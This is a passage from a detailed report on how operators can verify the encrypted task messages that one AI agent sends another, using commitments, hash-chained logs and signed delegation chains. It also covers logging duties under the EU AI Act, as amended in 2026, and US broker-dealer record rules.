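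The provider could also decrypt individual tasks on request. This protects its secrets better, since it can limit requests to real incidents and refuse a customer who asks for thousands of tasks. Vaughan notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether its compliance service keeps readable copies. Without a commitment, the operator would have to trust that the text the provider discloses is what the child received. Disclosure on request, backed by a commitment, therefore seems most likely to satisfy both OpenAI and its customers.

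An independent auditor could check what a commitment does not prove by examining the server's own records of what it gave the child. Without releasing the task's wording, the auditor could tell the operator that the task omitted the database. Wijk and colleagues had this kind of access when they worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, but what they could see depended on which transcripts OpenAI had found. Few operators would pay for such an investigation in a case involving 40 photographs.

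Operators can protect the records they already have with a hash-chained log. Each entry e gets a hash that also covers the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Changing the shop task in entry 12 changes that entry's hash and every hash after it. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute those hashes, so the operator should regularly copy the latest hash to a place that neither the agents nor the log's administrator can alter.

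Bernstein's *Signed A2A message receipts* describes a working tool of this kind. The tool gives each message between agents a signed receipt and links the receipts in a log. It checks each signature against a public key stored in the receipt. This check shows only that the receipt is intact, because a forger could write a new receipt with a new key. The tool therefore also compares every receipt with the log and with a separate journal of the task.

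If the parent logged a test that it never sent, chaining would preserve the false entry just as it would a true one. Chaining is more useful for the ciphertext, because if the provider later agrees to decrypt the shop task, the operator can show that the ciphertext hasn't changed since the day of the deletions.

### Permission to delete and the wording of the task

Much of the research on delegation is about whether an agent had permission to act, rather than whether the record matches what the child received. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes credentials that let an outside service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and what that person has allowed it to do. It compares granting this permission to letting a calendar application read one's appointments. In a signed delegation chain, each agent passes some of its permissions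 to the next and signs the transfer.

For the clean-up, the operator might sign a credential that lets the root delete images anywhere on the site, and the root might sign one that lets the shop child delete images only in the shop's folder. Afterwards, the chain would prove that the child was allowed to delete those 40 files. But the chain would be the same under A, B and C, because the child had the same permission whatever its task message said and whatever compaction removed.

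The chain becomes evidence of wording only if the signature also covers the text or a hash of it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol already does this. As *Provable Authority* (2026) describes it, the user's signed authorisation includes a hash of the transaction's contents, so a shop can't use a signature for one purchase to charge for another. *Provable Authority* proposes a stricter protocol for both agents and people, which checks each action against the organisation's current record of who may do what and then issues a single-use credential.

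AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP01 Encrypt and sign inter-agent messages* recommends signing messages that pass through queues and having the receiving agent verify the signatures before it acts. An operator who runs all the agents can do this today. A draft published by the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, would add similar signing to the Agent2Agent protocol. The sender would sign each message along with its purpose and an expiry date, and the recipient would have to reject resent messages.

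A signature on the outgoing message still doesn't prove that it arrived. IETF's *Agent Control Delivery Evidence* (2026), another draft, would require separate evidence that the sender issued an instruction, that the recipient observed it and that it had an effect. The draft includes a warning that a missing acknowledgement doesn't prove that delivery failed. It sets requirements for the evidence but doesn't define a receipt format.

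*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes a framework that treats delegation as a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, and also requires clear roles and clear intent. A parent that left "unused" undefined would not meet the requirement for clear intent, even if every signature were valid. The framework is meant to guide future protocols and is not itself a protocol.

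Codex has early support for signed agent identities. *Agent Identity Stack Complete* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that version 0.121.0, released in April 2026, could register identities for agents if the user turned on an experimental setting. According to *Commit Graph*, a copy of Codex's development history, later changes let Codex log in to OpenAI's servers with an agent's identity token. Such a token can help show which agent made a request, but not what its parent told it to do.

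### What operators can use now

| Method | Whom the operator still has to trust about the wording | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Second text written by the parent | The parent's model | Available in Remizov's fork |
| Signed commitment, opened on request | The provider, for delivery to the child | Facebook uses the technique for chat; OpenAI's sample records don't include it |
| Second key, held by the operator or in escrow | The provider, for delivery to the child | Technically possible; OpenAI's sample records show no sign of it |
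| Decryption on request, without a commitment | The provider, for both the text and its delivery | OpenAI hasn't said whether its compliance service keeps readable copies |
| Independent auditor | The auditor, and the provider's selection of records | Used for OpenAI's own incident in July 2026 |
| Hash-chained log | Whoever wrote the entry | Available in tools such as Bernstein |
| Signed chain of permissions | Whoever reports the task, unless the signature covers its text | Codex has early support for agent identities; the fuller schemes are proposals |

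## What record-keeping rules require

None of the rules that commentators usually cite expressly requires an operator to keep readable task messages. The European Union's AI Act requires logs for certain systems, but it doesn't mention instructions between agents, and its logging duties haven't taken effect yet. US brokerage firms already have strict record-keeping duties, which might cover some task messages.

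### What the AI Act requires in a log

The logging rules apply only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as those that filter job applications. Under the Act, a deployer is anyone who uses such a system professionally, and an operator is normally a deployer. A provider is anyone who develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into use under their own name. An operator who builds a screening program on OpenAI's models can therefore be both the program's provider and its deployer. "System provider" below means a provider in this sense.

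| Article | Who has the duty | What they have to do | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | System provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically | The system's lifetime |
| 19 | System provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control | As long as suits the system's purpose, and at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control | As long as suits the system's purpose, and at least six months |

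Other laws, especially those on personal data, can change the six-month minimum. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, banks and other financial institutions keep these logs with the documents that EU financial law already requires.

The European Commission's online copy of *Article 12* describes which events to record by the purpose they serve. The log must help people identify situations in which the system may become dangerous or has changed substantially, and it must support monitoring by the provider after the system is on the market and by the deployer during use. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. These logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

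None of the three articles mentions prompts, task messages or instructions from one agent to another. The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 regulation that amends the Act, left all three articles unchanged. It does include "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the kinds of system that certification bodies can apply to assess.

### "Full reconstructability" is not in Article 12

Article 12 of the Act requires "a level of traceability" that is appropriate to the system's intended purpose. In his July 2026 article on auditability, Vaughan quotes Article 12 as requiring "full reconstructability of algorithmic decisions", but that phrase isn't in the official text. His footnote links to a third party's page about the Act.

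The two standards could lead to different logs. To reconstruct a decision fully, an investigator would presumably need everything the agent had read, including its task message, its inherited context and whatever replaced them at compaction. Appropriate traceability may require much less, depending on the system's purpose. *Record-Keeping*, appliedAI Institute's guide for engineers, discusses reconstruction under Article 12, but the term there means retracing how developers produced a model. The guide presents this as a technique rather than a legal requirement.

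### The duties begin in December 2027

Vaughan also says the Act's "broad enforcement provisions" apply from 2 August 2026, and treats Article 12 as one of them. That date is right for the Act in general. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) says the Digital Omnibus kept the general application date but made exceptions for provisions with their own dates.

The logging articles are among those exceptions. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July and in force since 27 July, sets the new dates. The duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Legislators delayed the duties because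 technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

If a high-risk system is already in use when the record-keeping duties begin, they apply to it only after a significant change in its design. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. An operator who regularly moves agents to newer models may find it hard to tell whether the design has changed significantly.

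### A coding assistant in a regulated firm

The Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their intended purpose. Annex III includes assessing people's creditworthiness but not writing software, so a coding assistant doesn't become high-risk because a bank uses it. If Codex writes part of a credit-scoring program, Article 12 applies to the logs of the finished program. The program's developer also has to document how it was built, but this duty doesn't require keeping every message between the coding agents.

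A system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product. Under the Digital Omnibus, systems used only for non-safety aspects of tasks such as automation, convenience or quality control no longer count as safety components, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

The image clean-up fits neither category, so the AI Act doesn't require the operator to keep the shop child's task, either now or after December 2027. This would be true even if a bank owned the shop.

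### When the child screens job applicants

Suppose the operator uses the same arrangement of agents to screen 600 job applications, and asks the root agent to reject anyone with less than five years' experience. The root agent tells a child agent to reject anyone without five years of *continuous* experience, and the child rejects 40 qualified people who had taken parental leave. The operator can read the 40 rejections, but the word "continuous" may appear only in the encrypted message between the agents.

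This system would be high-risk. The Act exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, which might cover a child agent that only converts applications to a common format, but wouldn't cover one that rejects applicants.

An operator that built the screening program itself has the duties of both provider and deployer from 2 December 2027. It must design the program to record relevant events, keep the logs for at least six months, monitor how the program works and tell applicants that it is using such a system. The 30-day limits on Claude Code's transcripts and OpenAI's compliance logs would be too short, so the operator would have to make its own copies.

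The Act also gives the operator some leverage over OpenAI. Under Article 25(4), the system provider and the company that supplies its model or tools must agree in writing on the information and technical access the system provider needs to comply. The Digital Omnibus makes breaching this duty punishable by a fine. An operator could argue that the information includes readable task messages, but the argument works only if Article 12 requires them to be readable.

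Under a second provision, an operator that turns a general product, such as Codex, into the screening system becomes the system's provider. The original provider must then help with documentation, known failures and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

### Would ciphertext count as a log?

The logging articles don't apply yet, so no authority can have enforced them against an operator whose tasks are encrypted.

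Logs containing ciphertext arguably comply with Article 12, which requires a record of events but doesn't expressly require that the deployer be able to read every field. For many systems, the readable parts of Codex's log could be enough to notice a problem, and an authority that needed the wording of a task could ask OpenAI for it. An operator could also argue that Article 26(6) covers only logs under its control, and that it had kept all of those.

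The argument about control is weaker for an operator who built the system. Articles 19 and 26(6) cover only logs under the operator's control, but Article 12, which governs how the provider designs the system, has no such limit. An authority could reply that the operator chose a way of delegating that withheld the text of the messages.

Keeping only ciphertext in the hiring case also fits poorly with the purposes in Article 12. The word "continuous" creates the risk to applicants, so the message containing it is plausibly an event relevant to identifying that risk. Someone monitoring the results might notice that applicants who are parents do badly, but would not know whether the parent agent set an unfair criterion or the child agent misapplied a fair one. Keeping the ciphertext for six months achieves little if OpenAI can no longer decrypt it by then.

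*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that even readable logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI do together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, which such logs don't capture. The paper is about people working with AI, not agents instructing other agents, and no authority has to follow its proposed interpretation. But if authorities accepted it, an operator would find it hard to defend a log that hides the delegation.

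Ciphertext alone looks like a poor basis for compliance in the hiring case, though it might be adequate for a high-risk system in which the task messages are routine and the results show everything that matters. The European Commission may settle the question in the guidelines that the amended Act provides for on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26. An operator designing a screening system now would be safer delegating through its own program, which can save each task as plain text.

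### US broker-dealers

FINRA, the industry body that supervises broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves) in the United States, added a section on generative AI to its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Vaughan cites the report as a warning about agents that act without approval, exceed their authority or make decisions that are hard to trace. All three are among the seven risks that FINRA lists, but the report imposes no record-keeping duties in response. It says that monitoring "may include" storing prompt and output logs, and that firms may wish to consider how to track agents' actions. GRC Report's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Sharpens Focus on AI* confirms that FINRA's report creates no new rules, though FINRA's examiners will look at how firms manage AI.

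The binding duties are older and apply whatever technology a firm uses. They come mainly from Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 under the Securities Exchange Act. Rule 17a-3 lists the records a firm must make, and Rule 17a-4 sets how long and in what form it must keep them. A firm generally has to keep communications about its business, including email and chat messages, for three years. Rule 17a-4 also covers internal communications, but FINRA's report doesn't address whether these include messages between a firm's AI agents.

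A message's content may matter more than who or what wrote it. Suppose a parent agent tells a child agent to sell 500 shares from a customer's account if the price falls below $40. Rule 17a-3 requires a record of each order and of other instructions to buy or sell securities. If the child places the order through the firm's own trading tool, the tool call shows the account and the number of shares in plain text. But the price condition might appear only in the encrypted task.

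If such a message is a required record, ciphertext would satisfy only part of the rules. Electronic records must be stored so that nobody can overwrite or erase them, or with an audit trail of any changes. A firm can store ciphertext either way, but Rule 17a-4 also requires the firm's system to be able to produce records in a form people can read, which it can't do without OpenAI's help. In its report, FINRA criticises firms for a similar failure, converting paper files to electronic records without checking that the results were "accurate, complete and readable".

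If the message isn't a required record, these rules don't require the firm to keep it in any form. The instruction to clean up the images probably isn't a required record, even if the images are on a broker-dealer's website. The firm may have to keep copies of promotional pages it published, but that duty doesn't cover the instruction.

FINRA also expects firms to check whether outside suppliers can meet the record rules. It recommends, for example, simulating an examination by requesting records from the supplier. A broker-dealer could run a trial delegation and ask OpenAI for the exact text of the task. If OpenAI can't or won't supply it, the firm should not use encrypted delegation for orders or customer communications.

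### What auditors and advisers ask for

Professional advice often goes further than the law. In *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI*, the law firm Snell & Wilmer recommends that contracts with suppliers cover auditability, permitted actions and the right to monitor in real time. It also advises firms to log, supervise and be able to reverse an AI system's automated responses to security threats.

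IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written for the old August 2026 deadline, lists evidence that deployers often lack. To show human oversight, for example, a deployer needs more than an organisation chart. It should be able to name the reviewer and say what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. The deployer should also have proof that it keeps its logs.

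According to Vaughan, the consulting firm McKinsey advises companies to record agents' prompts, actions, decisions, changes in internal state and intermediate reasoning. He reasonably takes "prompts" to include the instructions that agents receive from one another. But a Codex operator couldn't meet McKinsey's standard even with Remizov's readable copies of the tasks, because OpenAI also encrypts the reasoning.

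An operator can agree to a less demanding standard with its auditor in advance. For the hiring system, the auditor might pick ten rejected applicants and ask for the criterion the child agent received in each case, the reason it gave and the name of the person who reviewed the rejection. The operator could supply all three if its own program had sent and logged the tasks. If it had only ciphertext, it could show that a task existed but would have to infer the criterion from the child's behaviour.
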